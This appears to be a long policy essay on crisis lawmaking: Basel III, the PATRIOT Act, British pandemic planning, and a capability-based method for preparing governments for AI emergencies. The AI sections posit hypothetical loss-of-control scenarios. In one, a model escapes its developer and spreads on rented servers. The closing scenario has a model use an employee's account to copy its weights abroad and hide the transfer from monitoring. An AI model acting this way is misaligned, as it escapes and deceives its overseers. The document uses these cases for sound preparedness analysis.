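In 2009 the Basel Committee grew from 13 countries to 27 countries and territories. The new members included China, India, Brazil and South Africa, so the crisis gave large emerging economies a seat. But they joined after the forum's report had set out much of the agenda, and they had to work with methods that richer countries had developed over decades. Neither body admitted any low-income countries, and South Africa was the only African member of either.

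The rules affected the excluded countries anyway. Foreign banks play a large part in many poor economies and follow capital rules set for their parent companies. Governments outside the committee did not have to adopt Basel III, but investors and international institutions often treat such standards as a sign of sound regulation.

Trade finance shows how little say these countries had. Importers in poor countries often need a bank to guarantee payment before a foreign supplier will ship goods. These guarantees usually last a few months, but the capital rules treated many of them as if they lasted at least a year, which made them more expensive. The Basel Committee relaxed this treatment for low-income countries in October 2011, ten months after publishing Basel III, following discussions with the World Bank, the World Trade Organization and the International Chamber of Commerce. Poorer countries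 benefited from the change, but others had argued for it on their behalf.

The G20 governments could have chosen a more inclusive process. The president of the UN General Assembly convened a commission led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, which called in 2009 for a global economic council that would represent all regions. The G20 governments instead left the rules with the bodies they controlled. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board set up regional groups through which non-members can comment on its work, but its members still make the decisions.

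### Did the reforms work?

Defenders of Basel III point to 2020, when banks entered the COVID-19 pandemic with far more capital than in 2008 and kept lending. But governments and central banks also supported borrowers and markets on an enormous scale, so the pandemic was not a clean test of the rules. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed in California, and the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover of Credit Suisse to prevent its collapse. Silicon Valley Bank's failure is weak evidence about the full Basel rules, because Congress and US regulators had relaxed them for banks of that size in 2018 and 2019. Credit Suisse is harder for defenders to explain, because customers withdrew their money even though the bank had reported capital well above the minimum.

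Some economists think the rules were far too weak from the beginning. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argued in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013) that banks should fund 20 to 30 per cent of their total assets with equity, compared with the 3 per cent minimum in Basel III. Banks reply that higher requirements make loans more expensive. The reforms made large banks less likely to go bankrupt, but the evidence does not show whether they went far enough.

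### Shared losses and a known remedy

Governments had strong reasons to cooperate in 2008 because they were all losing money. In the days after the American rescue law passed, seven European countries had to nationalise failing institutions. The Treasury coordinated its announcement of the share purchases with other G7 governments, the law firm Davis Polk told its clients in *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008). China and other exporters suffered as trade collapsed, and no major power could expect to gain from letting the crisis continue.

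The causes were also fairly clear once the panic began. Most specialists could agree that banks had too little capital and depended too heavily on short-term borrowing, although officials had been wrong about a good deal in advance, including the size of the losses and the effect of Lehman's failure. Supervisors already had the right to inspect banks' accounts and had been measuring capital for twenty years, so the negotiators could argue mainly about numbers.

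An AI crisis might have none of these features. If an AI system helped attackers damage one country's power grid, that country's rivals would share little of the loss and might be suspects. Investigators might be unable to show whether the developer, the user or the system's training was at fault. Regulators have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, so they have no equivalent of the bank capital requirement that was raised from 2 to 7 per cent after 2008. China already objects to inspections that would expose its companies' models. A failure of AI services that banks in every large economy depended on would be more like 2008, because the losses would be shared and financial regulators would already have some authority over the banks.

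## The USA PATRIOT Act, 2001: earlier proposals passed in haste

The reforms that followed Chernobyl and the financial crisis grew out of ideas many specialists already considered sensible. After a crisis, legislators may also pass proposals they had previously rejected. On 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which gave American police and intelligence agencies wider powers to search homes, tap phones and collect records. Congress had rejected versions of several of these powers in the previous decade.

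### From proposal to law in five weeks

Attorney General John Ashcroft delivered the administration's proposal to Congress on 19 September. Viet Dinh was its chief architect at the Justice Department, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chief Architect of Patriot Act to Quit* (2003). Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, negotiated changes to it and described the talks in a speech on 9 October, printed in the Congressional Record as *The Uniting and Strengthening America Act of 2001* (2001).

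Senate leaders kept the bill out of committee, where members would normally have examined and amended it. Ashcroft stayed at the committee's hearing for an hour and three quarters, which was too short for every member to ask a question. On 30 September the administration agreed that judges should oversee the sharing of wiretap and grand jury information with intelligence agencies, but it withdrew its agreement within two days. Leahy said he went along with some proposals despite misgivings, for the sake of national unity. According to a law professor's article for the History News Network, *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), most House Democrats got a copy of the bill only shortly before they voted. The House passed the final text on 24 October by 357 votes to 66, and the Senate passed it the next day by 98 to 1.

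### Roving wiretaps, secret searches and call tracing

A roving wiretap order follows a person from phone to phone instead of naming a telephone line, as an ordinary order does. Since 1986, criminal investigators had been able to get roving orders if a suspect was trying to evade surveillance. After a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in April 1995, the Clinton administration wanted to make the orders easier to obtain. In April 1996, Joe Biden told the Senate that this would change very little, and that some House members imagined FBI vans eavesdropping on homes as they drove past (Congressional Record, 1996). Congress left the change out of that month's antiterrorism law, which Representative Charles Schumer called "the glaring omission" (Los Angeles Times, 1996).

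In July 1996 another bomb exploded, this time at the Atlanta Olympics. Negotiators agreed on the outline of a new bill that included roving wiretaps, but the talks stalled over privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hopes Dim for Fast Action on Anti-Terrorism Measure*. The House then passed a bill without the roving wiretaps. Bob Barr, the Republican who led the opposition, condemned "knee-jerk" reactions to tragedies, as quoted in RCR Wireless' *Anti-Terrorism Legislation Including Wiretap Provision Passed*.

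Congress relaxed the rule for criminal cases in 1998. Section 206 of the PATRIOT Act then allowed roving orders in investigations under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), in which a special court considers the government's requests in secret. A FISA order can describe the target instead if the name is unknown, and agents do not have to tell the target afterwards, although they generally must in criminal cases. Section 206 thus closely resembled the proposal that failed in 1996, but applied to a more secretive kind of investigation.

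Section 213, which allows secret searches, can be traced more clearly to earlier proposals. Federal agents who search a home normally leave a copy of the warrant. Two appeals courts had let them delay this notice, usually for no more than seven days, if they took nothing. The Clinton administration then drafted an encryption bill with a clause that would have written secret searches into law. In May 2000 Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, found similar clauses in a methamphetamine bill and a bankruptcy bill. He warned in *CESA lives* (2000) that the clause would apply to ordinary criminal cases. The Senate had already passed the clause under the heading "Notice Clarification", according to *Fourth Amendment Sneak Attack*, an article from the same period. If WorldNetDaily's *Senate Bill Rewrites Search-Seizure Laws* (2000) is right, a public outcry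 then stopped the methamphetamine bill.

Ashcroft's September 2001 proposal would have allowed agents to delay notice of a search for up to 90 days and to take property secretly. Leahy got the delay limited to a "reasonable" period and secret seizures limited to cases where the government could show a need for them. The House Judiciary Committee removed the provision from its bill, but the final law included it. Like the 2000 clause, it covers any federal crime.

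Section 216 dealt with tracing calls, which did need a new law. In 1996 a hacker broke into Defense Department computers through a computer at Harvard University. Investigators obtained a court order for the local phone company, which could only tell them that the calls came from a long-distance carrier. By the time the investigators applied for a second order, the hacker had disconnected.

Leahy had been proposing changes to this law since 1998, at first with Ashcroft, then a senator. By 2000 his bill had three parts. A single order would apply nationwide, the rules would cover computer traffic as well as phone lines, and judges could check the facts behind a request instead of having to approve whatever a prosecutor certified. The Clinton administration and the House Judiciary Committee had supported the third part in 2000. The Bush administration rejected this check on the power, so Congress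 adopted only the two parts that widened it.

Congress refused these powers in the 1990s partly because many conservatives distrusted Clinton's law enforcement agencies. In 1995 Ashcroft had voted with most Republicans against letting the government start emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases without waiting for a court order. Even with a finished text and a recent bombing, supporters could not get the powers through in 1996. They succeeded in 2001, when a Republican president made the request after attacks that had killed nearly 3,000 people.

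### Section 215 and the telephone records

Section 215 also grew from an earlier request. Eight days after the Oklahoma City bombing, FBI director Louis Freeh asked Congress for more authority to collect hotel and bank records of people linked to terrorist groups, but Congress cut most of his request from the 1996 law. By 2001 FISA covered the records of hotels, transport companies, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, but the FBI had to give specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was working for a foreign power, a term that included terrorist groups. Section 215 extended the power to "any tangible things" and required only a statement that the FBI wanted them for an intelligence or terrorism investigation (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). In 2006 Congress tightened this slightly by requiring reasonable grounds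 to believe the records were relevant.

The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk shortly after the attacks, relying on other legal authority until the government began using section 215 in 2006. The FISA court accepted that nearly everyone's records could be relevant, because terrorists' calls were somewhere among them. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

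The public learned of this in June 2013, when newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. That December one federal judge found the programme probably unconstitutional, and eleven days later another upheld it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that the collection went beyond what section 215 allowed (ZwillGen, 2015), and the section expired a few weeks later.

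Congress let section 215 lapse on 1 June 2015 and revived it a day later, with new limits, in the USA FREEDOM Act. The government now had to name a person, account, address, device or similar identifier, and could no longer demand all the records from a region or a phone company. In terrorism cases, if Alice called Bob and Bob called Charles, an order naming Alice's number could produce the records of both calls. But phone companies sent the NSA some records it had no right to receive, and in 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting three years' worth of data.

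The section expired again on 15 March 2020. The House and the Senate had passed different renewal bills by May but never reconciled them, and Congress had still not renewed the section when Liu wrote a year later. The law returned to its wording of 25 October 2001, although the government could keep using the wider power in investigations that had begun, or for offences committed, before the expiry date.

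### What the sunset clauses achieved

Congress had set section 215 and 15 other provisions to expire at the end of 2005 unless it renewed them, an arrangement known as a sunset clause. Sections 213 and 216, which covered secret searches and call tracing, were permanent from the start (Congressional Research Service, 2005), so no deadline forced Congress to vote on them again.

In March 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 temporary provisions permanent and kept expiry dates on the other two, roving wiretaps and section 215. *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society*, a study of that renewal, says the debate took place in "virtually complete darkness" because the administration released almost no details of how it had used the powers. Still, critics won some changes. Companies that received a section 215 order could challenge it before the FISA court, and agents had to tell the court, normally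 within ten days, when they began tapping a new phone under a roving order.

Congress extended section 215 at least eight times, so a power meant to last four years lasted more than eighteen. Four of these extensions came between December 2009 and May 2011, while the bulk collection was under way without the public's knowledge. The deadlines alone did not uncover the programme or stop it. After Snowden's disclosures, however, the June 2015 deadline pressed the power's supporters to accept limits, because the power would lapse if Congress did nothing. Without a sunset clause, reformers would have had to pass a repeal against the objections of the intelligence agencies and probably the president.

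A later surveillance power shows that an expiry can change little in practice. Section 702 of FISA, which dates from 2008, lets the government make American companies help it monitor foreigners abroad. Congress let it lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection was to continue because a court authorises it a year at a time (Michigan Public, 2026). A deadline can still give one senator leverage to obtain information. In April, Senator Ron Wyden agreed to a 45-day extension after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised to press for the release of a secret court ruling (The Washington Times, 2026).

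### The case for the Act

Defenders of the Act regard the earlier refusals as mistakes that the attacks exposed. According to the Congressional Record, one senator argued in 1996 that what is good enough for the Mafia should be good enough for terrorists. On this view, it made no sense that agents could follow a drug dealer from phone to phone but not a foreign terrorist. Leahy himself found the justification for the change to roving wiretaps compelling, and he accepted the FBI's case for easier access to records.

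Their best example is the "wall", the rules that kept intelligence officers and criminal investigators from sharing information. The Hoover Institution's *Skating on Stilts* describes agents who, days before the attacks, were preparing to search for a terrorist suspect inside the United States. Officials told them that they should not have the information and forbade them to act on it. Section 218 weakened the wall by allowing FISA surveillance when foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose", rather than "the purpose" as the law had previously required.

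Defenders also say that the government used the new powers sparingly. Howard Coble, a Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on crime and terrorism, said that only 61 of 32,000 federal search warrants had involved delayed notice and that the power "has not been abused" (The Washington Times, 2005). Former New York mayor Rudolph Giuliani argued that Congress had passed the Act after six weeks of intense scrutiny.

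The argument about the wall strongly supports section 218, but it does little to justify secret searches in ordinary criminal cases or the bulk collection of phone records. Coble's figure covers only secret searches, and he gave it the year before the government began using section 215 for bulk collection. Leahy also rejected claims that the new powers could have prevented the attacks.

### Who benefits from preparation

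The Act's history supports a general objection to preparing laws for a crisis, which is that preparation helps whoever has a draft ready. In Kingdon's account of policy windows, a proposal has to be ready and politically acceptable, but it does not have to be good. Government agencies are more likely than most to have a draft, because they have permanent staff and proposals from earlier years. The powers they obtain tend to outlast the emergency, because the agencies come to depend on them and nobody wants to be blamed for removing them if another attack follows. The same objection applies to drafts for an AI crisis, whether governments or companies write them.

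Having more people prepare would not necessarily be enough. Leahy had prepared, and it gained him only what the administration did not mind giving. He used the Act to pass large parts of an older bill on compensation for crime victims, as well as a counterterrorism fund he had proposed in August. He also narrowed many of the administration's definitions. But he did not get the court checks he most wanted, even where he had a finished text.

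Critics and reformers have proposed more specific safeguards, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Public drafting before a crisis gives opponents time to find faults. Publicity helped stop the secret search clause in 2000. In February 2003, the Center for Public Integrity published a leaked Justice Department draft of a second PATRIOT Act, and the uproar helped keep it from reaching Congress as a bill. But both defeats happened in calmer periods, and the secret search clause became law in the 2001 PATRIOT Act. Earlier debate can expose a bad proposal but may not keep it out of an emergency law.

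A narrow trigger limits when officials may use a power. Ashcroft's first proposal listed more than 40 "terrorism" offences, and Leahy pointed out that a teenager who damaged NASA's website by flooding it with messages could have faced life in prison. The Senate shortened the list, which shows that legislators can narrow a trigger even under great pressure. Section 215 shows the limits of this safeguard, since the FISA court interpreted "relevant" so broadly that it covered almost every phone call in the country. The 2015 requirement to name a person, account or device left much less room for interpretation.

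Court review worked much better when someone argued against the government in public. The FISA court heard mainly from the government and approved the bulk collection of phone records for years. An appeals court ruled against the programme in a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Before Snowden's disclosures, the ACLU could not show that the programme affected it.

Mandatory evaluation depends on evaluators having access to records and reporting in time. The Justice Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, was supposed to review the use of section 215, but a vacancy in the post delayed a report for years. In 2015 the FBI was still blacking out parts of the records it gave him, according to the blog emptywheel. The oversight board's 2014 finding was far more useful to reformers, but it came more than seven years after the programme moved to section 215.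 Even good access may not settle disagreements. Congress made 56 changes to section 702 in 2024, yet two years later supporters and critics disagreed about what the figures on its use showed, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026).

The evidence is clearest for sunset clauses, because section 215 did eventually expire. But that took more than eighteen years and a leak that Congress had not planned for. A sunset clause would probably work better if the government had to publish, well before each vote, how it had used the power, and if an extension required changes to the text, though the PATRIOT Act did not test that combination.

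## COVID-19: why plans and exercises failed, and a planning method meant to do better

The American agencies that wanted wider surveillance powers in 2001 had suitable texts ready. Britain prepared for a pandemic far more openly and at greater length, with a published strategy, a ranked list of national risks and large exercises. In 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed it was among the world's best prepared countries. Much of this work was of little use against COVID-19. Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1*, that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". By June 2023 official figures showed more than 225,000 deaths involving the disease in the United Kingdom.

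### What British planners assumed

The Department of Health published its Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in 2011 and had not updated it when COVID-19 arrived. Officials had intended it to be adaptable to other diseases, but they abandoned nearly all of it immediately. It was part of a planning system with only two scenarios for infectious disease: an influenza pandemic, and an outbreak of some other new disease, which planners expected to stay small. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry compared the figures in three successive risk assessments.

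| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: other casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Planners modelled the other disease on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. In 2013 an expert committee had told the health department that a new disease was likely to emerge, but said it could not estimate how likely or how harmful the disease would be. The department still based its scenario on SARS alone.

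The planners also made opposite assumptions about whether the two diseases could be controlled. They expected influenza to spread through the population whatever the government did, so they prepared to cope with the sick and the dead. They expected basic contact tracing to stop the other disease. Nobody planned for trying to stop a disease that could spread as widely as influenza, which would require testing and tracing on a huge scale. Nor did anyone assess beforehand what damage restrictions on daily life might do. Britain's economic output fell by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown.

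The Inquiry rejected some departments' later description of the pandemic as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it, because the coronaviruses SARS and MERS had given enough warning. It also doubts officials' repeated claim, in risk assessments from 2008 to 2019, that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked the government for such a plan and never received one.

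The planners had reasons to concentrate on influenza. Experts across the Western world considered it the greatest pandemic threat, and the Inquiry agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, said the secretariat did not have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. The planners' influenza scenario had more than three times as many deaths as COVID-19 had caused in Britain by mid-2023. They did not underestimate how many people a pandemic could kill, but they had too few ways of slowing a disease down.

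### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people from ministries, the health service, local authorities and other bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day crisis simulation. Participants made decisions as if they were seven weeks into an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population, with a vaccine ordered but not yet delivered.

The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans, policies and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic. Organisations had their own plans, but these did not fit together and nobody had an overview of them. Social care services could not have looked after all the patients that hospitals would need to discharge, and local services were not ready for the number of deaths. The report listed 22 detailed lessons, but the government did not publish it until October 2020, months after a newspaper had printed a leaked copy.

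Officials had finished work on only eight of the 22 lessons when COVID-19 arrived. The government had set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in 2017, but from late 2018 it moved many of the staff to plan for leaving the European Union without a deal.

The work after Cygnus did produce a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill. It became the basis for the Coronavirus Act, which ministers introduced on 19 March 2020 and which became law six days later. The act let retired doctors and nurses return to work quickly, made it easier to hold court hearings by video and relaxed some duties of local councils. Most of its temporary powers were set to expire after two years. This is a clear case of a government adopting a ready-made law during a crisis, but the draft dealt mostly with the consequences of mass illness, which officials had rehearsed in Cygnus. To order people to stay at home, ministers relied on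 a public health act from 1984 and had to write the detailed rules in a hurry.

Cygnus could hardly have exposed the largest gap in the plans, because it started after the disease had spread everywhere. Participants never had to decide whether to test travellers, trace contacts or close workplaces to stop it. Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, had come closer. Its scenario was an outbreak of MERS in England, and participants asked for more work on quarantine and on tracking patients' contacts. Four years later, Britain still had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that it could expand in a pandemic.

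Hallett recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. After any emergency exercise, governments would have three months to publish the findings and six months to publish a plan for acting on them. Outside "red teams", groups whose job is to find faults, would regularly challenge official plans. In June 2025 the UK Government (2025) marked one of the ten recommendations as closed. It was among the cheaper ones to carry out, and called for publishing regular reports on the country's preparedness.

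### The Pandemic Agreement

International rules on pandemics changed far more slowly after COVID-19 than nuclear rules had after Chernobyl. The World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) vote, adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. WHO calls the agreement legally binding, but it does not bind anyone yet. Members had postponed its most disputed part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products companies develop from them, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they have finished the annex.

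Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Companies use these to develop vaccines, tests and treatments. In return, participating companies would give WHO rapid access during a pandemic to the equivalent of 20 per cent of their production as it left the factory, according to Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026). WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need, with special attention to developing countries.

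A country that discovers a new virus has to hand over its sample at the start and trust that it will get vaccines months later. During COVID-19, rich countries bought most of the early doses, so developing countries have little reason to trust an informal promise. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that when talks resumed in September 2026, virtually every regional group that spoke called for contracts with manufacturers.

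The African Group has proposed that countries or regions keep control of their samples and data. To access them, a manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or a regional centre and another with WHO on sharing its products, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*. The European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation over access to pathogens could derail the whole pandemic agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

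Members were supposed to approve the annex in May 2026, but on 1 May they agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with what the negotiators called significant progress. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow between January and March. The new deadline is the assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if the annex is approved then, the agreement will need 60 ratifications to enter into force, whereas the nuclear notification convention needed the consent of three states.

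Governments already had a model for the annex in WHO's 2011 arrangement for influenza viruses, under which vaccine manufacturers sign contracts promising WHO part of their output in a pandemic. The delay has more to do with what countries would have to give up, as it did in the nuclear case. The annex would require countries with large drug companies to let a share of the vaccines go abroad just when their own citizens wanted them most. Governments moved somewhat faster when they could change existing rules. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, which cover the reporting of outbreaks and bind nearly every country.

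A similar dispute could delay an AI agreement. Countries that rely on foreign AI systems might be asked to report failures and hand over their data, and they would probably want a promise of help or access to the technology in return.

### Ranking AI on a risk register

Governments choose which emergencies to prepare for partly through a national risk register, a list that ranks dangers by likelihood and impact. In Britain, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger and estimate how likely that scenario is and how much harm it would do. They leave out dangers that seem too improbable, which in 2019 meant anything with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next one to two years. The full assessment is secret, but since 2008 the government has published a version called the National Risk Register.

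A 2018 briefing for the new health secretary put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year and the worst-case toll at 750,000 deaths. Multiplying these gives an average of 22,500 deaths a year. The 2019 scenario for other new diseases had only 200 deaths in total, so it would have ranked far lower by this measure even if it had happened every year. This low estimate of harm effectively removed a coronavirus pandemic from consideration.

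Officials could at least base the likelihood of an influenza pandemic on the three that occurred in the twentieth century. There is no comparable record for AI crises, and experts' forecasts of when advanced systems will arrive differ enormously. If one expert puts the yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, the average toll is 10,000 deaths a year by the first estimate and 10 by the second. The same danger could therefore rank near the top of a risk register or near the bottom, depending on which estimate officials use.

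*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the British system unsuitable for AI. According to the paper, the January 2025 register treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term change that gradually makes society more vulnerable, rather than an acute risk that could become an emergency within days. The paper also objects that the secret assessment behind the register looks only two years ahead and still leaves out very unlikely events. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a study of five possible worlds that AI might lead to by 2030, but it did not focus on the capabilities the government would need in them.

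The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the British system in 2021, advised the government to consider each risk's possible impact and its own ability to prevent, reduce and respond to the harm, and not to base its priorities mainly on likelihood. Likelihood still matters, because no government can afford to prepare for everything. The Inquiry agreed with the Academy and added that planners should use the risks to decide what to build, then recalculate the risks based on what the country can actually do.

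### From scenarios to government capabilities

Capability-based planning starts with what a government would need to be able to do across many possible futures, without first deciding which is most likely. Defence and homeland security planners already use it. Mengesha and colleagues adapted it to AI crises in a paper they wrote in a programme run by Arcadia Impact.

The researchers began by collecting scenarios that differ as much as possible, in four classes: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they chose three yes-or-no questions, which give eight combinations of answers, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether someone intends the harm, whether a few actors or many have the technology, and whether the AI system takes the decisive action without human approval.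 In one combination, for example, a single company's security software might shut down the networks it was supposed to protect, without anyone intending it. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers chose the most severe.

This is meant to keep planners from filling the list with their current worries. American officials once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. That list still influenced planning long after the threats had changed.

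The next step is to list government capabilities, which are specific things a government can do in a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues define each one as an action on a target. For example, the action "contain" applied to the target "deployment" might mean ordering a company to withdraw an AI service. The targets include parts of the AI industry, such as computing power and models, and other things an emergency response may have to act on. They list 65 capabilities in total.

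Raters then check each capability against each scenario with three yes-or-no tests.

- **Applicable:** does the capability meet a need that arises in the scenario? If not, the raters leave everything else blank.
- **Deployable:** could a competent government put it together in time, without having prepared it specifically?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it because nothing else could realistically take its place?

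The researchers also give each measure two scores from 1 to 3. The score for effectiveness ranges from a negligible effect to changing the course of the crisis. The score for side effects, or "externalities", ranges from extra money and work for the government to severe harm, which lasts for years after the measure ends or falls on people whom the crisis itself hardly threatened. Keeping the scores separate prevents a powerful but destructive measure from looking moderately good.

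Timing greatly affects the ratings. For example, cutting off a computer account is more useful before an attack than after it. Raters so divide the scenario into stages and look for the earliest one at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the measure could still reach its target. They assess effectiveness, side effects and necessity at that stage. For deployability, they look for the last moment before delay would make the measure less effective or more harmful.

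Finally, the researchers apply decision rules, each representing a different attitude to risk. A capability's score under a rule is the share of all scenarios in which it passes.

| Rule | What a capability must achieve in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of at most 2 |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness of 3, side effects of at most 2 |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of 1 |
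| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 |
| Worst-case | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2, and the scenario has the highest severity |

Severity also runs from 1 to 3, where 1 is a national or system-wide emergency, 2 is a global catastrophe and 3 is a threat to humanity's existence.

### An invented example

The following scenarios, capabilities and ratings are invented. In the first scenario, a model escapes its developer's control and spreads through rented servers in one country, and experts fear for humanity's survival (severity 3). In the other three, criminals use a hijacked software supplier's account to attack hospitals (severity 1), a group releases a pathogen it designed with AI (severity 2), and an AI provider's failure stops bank payments (severity 1). The government is considering two capabilities, "joint response" (acting together with other governments)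 and "cut-off" (ordering data centres to disconnect a customer).

| Scenario | Capability | Applicable | Deployable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Side effects | No-regret | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped model | Joint response | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Escaped model | Cut-off | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Hospital attack | Joint response | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 1 | Pass | Fail |
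| Hospital attack | Cut-off | Yes | No | No | 3 | 3 | Fail | Fail |
| Pathogen | Joint response | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Pathogen | Cut-off | Yes | No | No | 1 | 2 | Fail | Fail |
| Payment failure | Joint response | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Payment failure | Cut-off | No | – | – | – | – | Fail | Fail |

Under the no-regret rule, joint response passes in all four scenarios and scores 4/4, or 1. Cut-off passes only against the escaped model and scores 1/4, or 0.25. It would stop the hospital attack, but disconnecting the supplier would also disable hospitals the criminals had not attacked. It does little about a pathogen that is already spreading, and it does not help when the problem is a service outage.

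The worst-case rule reverses the ranking. Only the escaped-model scenario has a severity of 3, so no capability can score more than 0.25. Cut-off scores 0.25 because it is effective and nothing can replace it. Joint response scores 0 because the government could disconnect the servers without foreign help. Joint response is necessary against the pathogen, but that scenario is not severe enough to count.

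A government that wanted something useful in most emergencies would start with joint response, while one that mainly wanted to guard against the worst case would start with cut-off. The second government would also have to prepare cut-off in advance because, according to the table, it could not arrange this in time. A single rating can change the result. If the escaped model had reached servers in several countries, raters would probably call joint response necessary, and the two capabilities would tie under the worst-case rule.

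### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tested the method on a library of 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers). Members of their own team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The researchers describe the results as illustrative and say they do not hold strongly to them.

Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions passed in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing an AI system's deployment scored highest, at 32 per cent. The researchers conclude that if this pattern holds, a government could start on coordination before agreeing on how likely a crisis is or how much risk it will accept. They suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies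 and allied regulators already exist.

This advice is sensible and cheap to follow, but the agreement between the rules is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Any capability that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule in a scenario must also pass the no-regret rule because the conditions overlap, so the rankings were likely to be similar from the start. Coordination can also be expected to help in nearly every emergency. The results about what a government could not improvise are more useful.

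The raters judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities would generally need preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could put together in time was largest for loss of control, at 62 per cent, and concentration of power, at 57 per cent. It was 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could meet more of the need. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a government that built half of them might gain very little. But the raters were guessing about measures that no state has used, and a few different answers about which capabilities were necessary would change this conclusion.

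The method also relies on some prediction. Mengesha and colleagues gave every scenario equal weight, so whoever chooses the scenarios decides which dangers count most. They acknowledge this and report that their library fits the government's "Take-off" world better than its "Slow Burn" world. A team that expected slower progress might have chosen different scenarios and reached different priorities. The method's advantage over a risk register is that others can see the choices and repeat the exercise with their own.

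Wider use would require much more work, because rating 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios means 1,820 combinations, most of which need several judgements from more than one expert. The researchers tried using language models as raters, but say the models would first have to be checked against human experts. Even a complete table would not show how to divide a budget, what a particular country can already do, or when it should activate a measure.

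British emergency planning already resembled much of this approach before COVID-19. Hammond told the Inquiry that planners used risk assessments to identify the capabilities the country needed, which officials would then adapt to events. A wider range of scenarios might have shown them that they needed mass testing and tracing, but it would not have stopped the government moving staff from work on the lessons of Cygnus to Brexit planning. In 2026 the National Capabilities Assessment, led by the Cabinet Office, examined all 23 of Britain's emergency response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues consider it Britain's only current route for preparing for a sudden AI crisis, but they found no public body responsible for working out which capabilities such a crisis would require.

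## What China, the European Union and the United States can do when an AI emergency begins

Mengesha and colleagues suggest testing whether a government is ready for an AI crisis by asking who would notice if an unreleased frontier model copied itself to rented cloud servers, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need to stop the model.

Suppose a company headquartered in China, the European Union or the United States is testing a new model internally. On a Friday night, the model uses an employee's account to copy its weights to servers abroad, rented from a foreign cloud provider, and hides the transfer from the company's monitoring software. The security team discovers this at eight on Saturday morning. The copy is running, but as far as anyone can tell, it has caused no harm.

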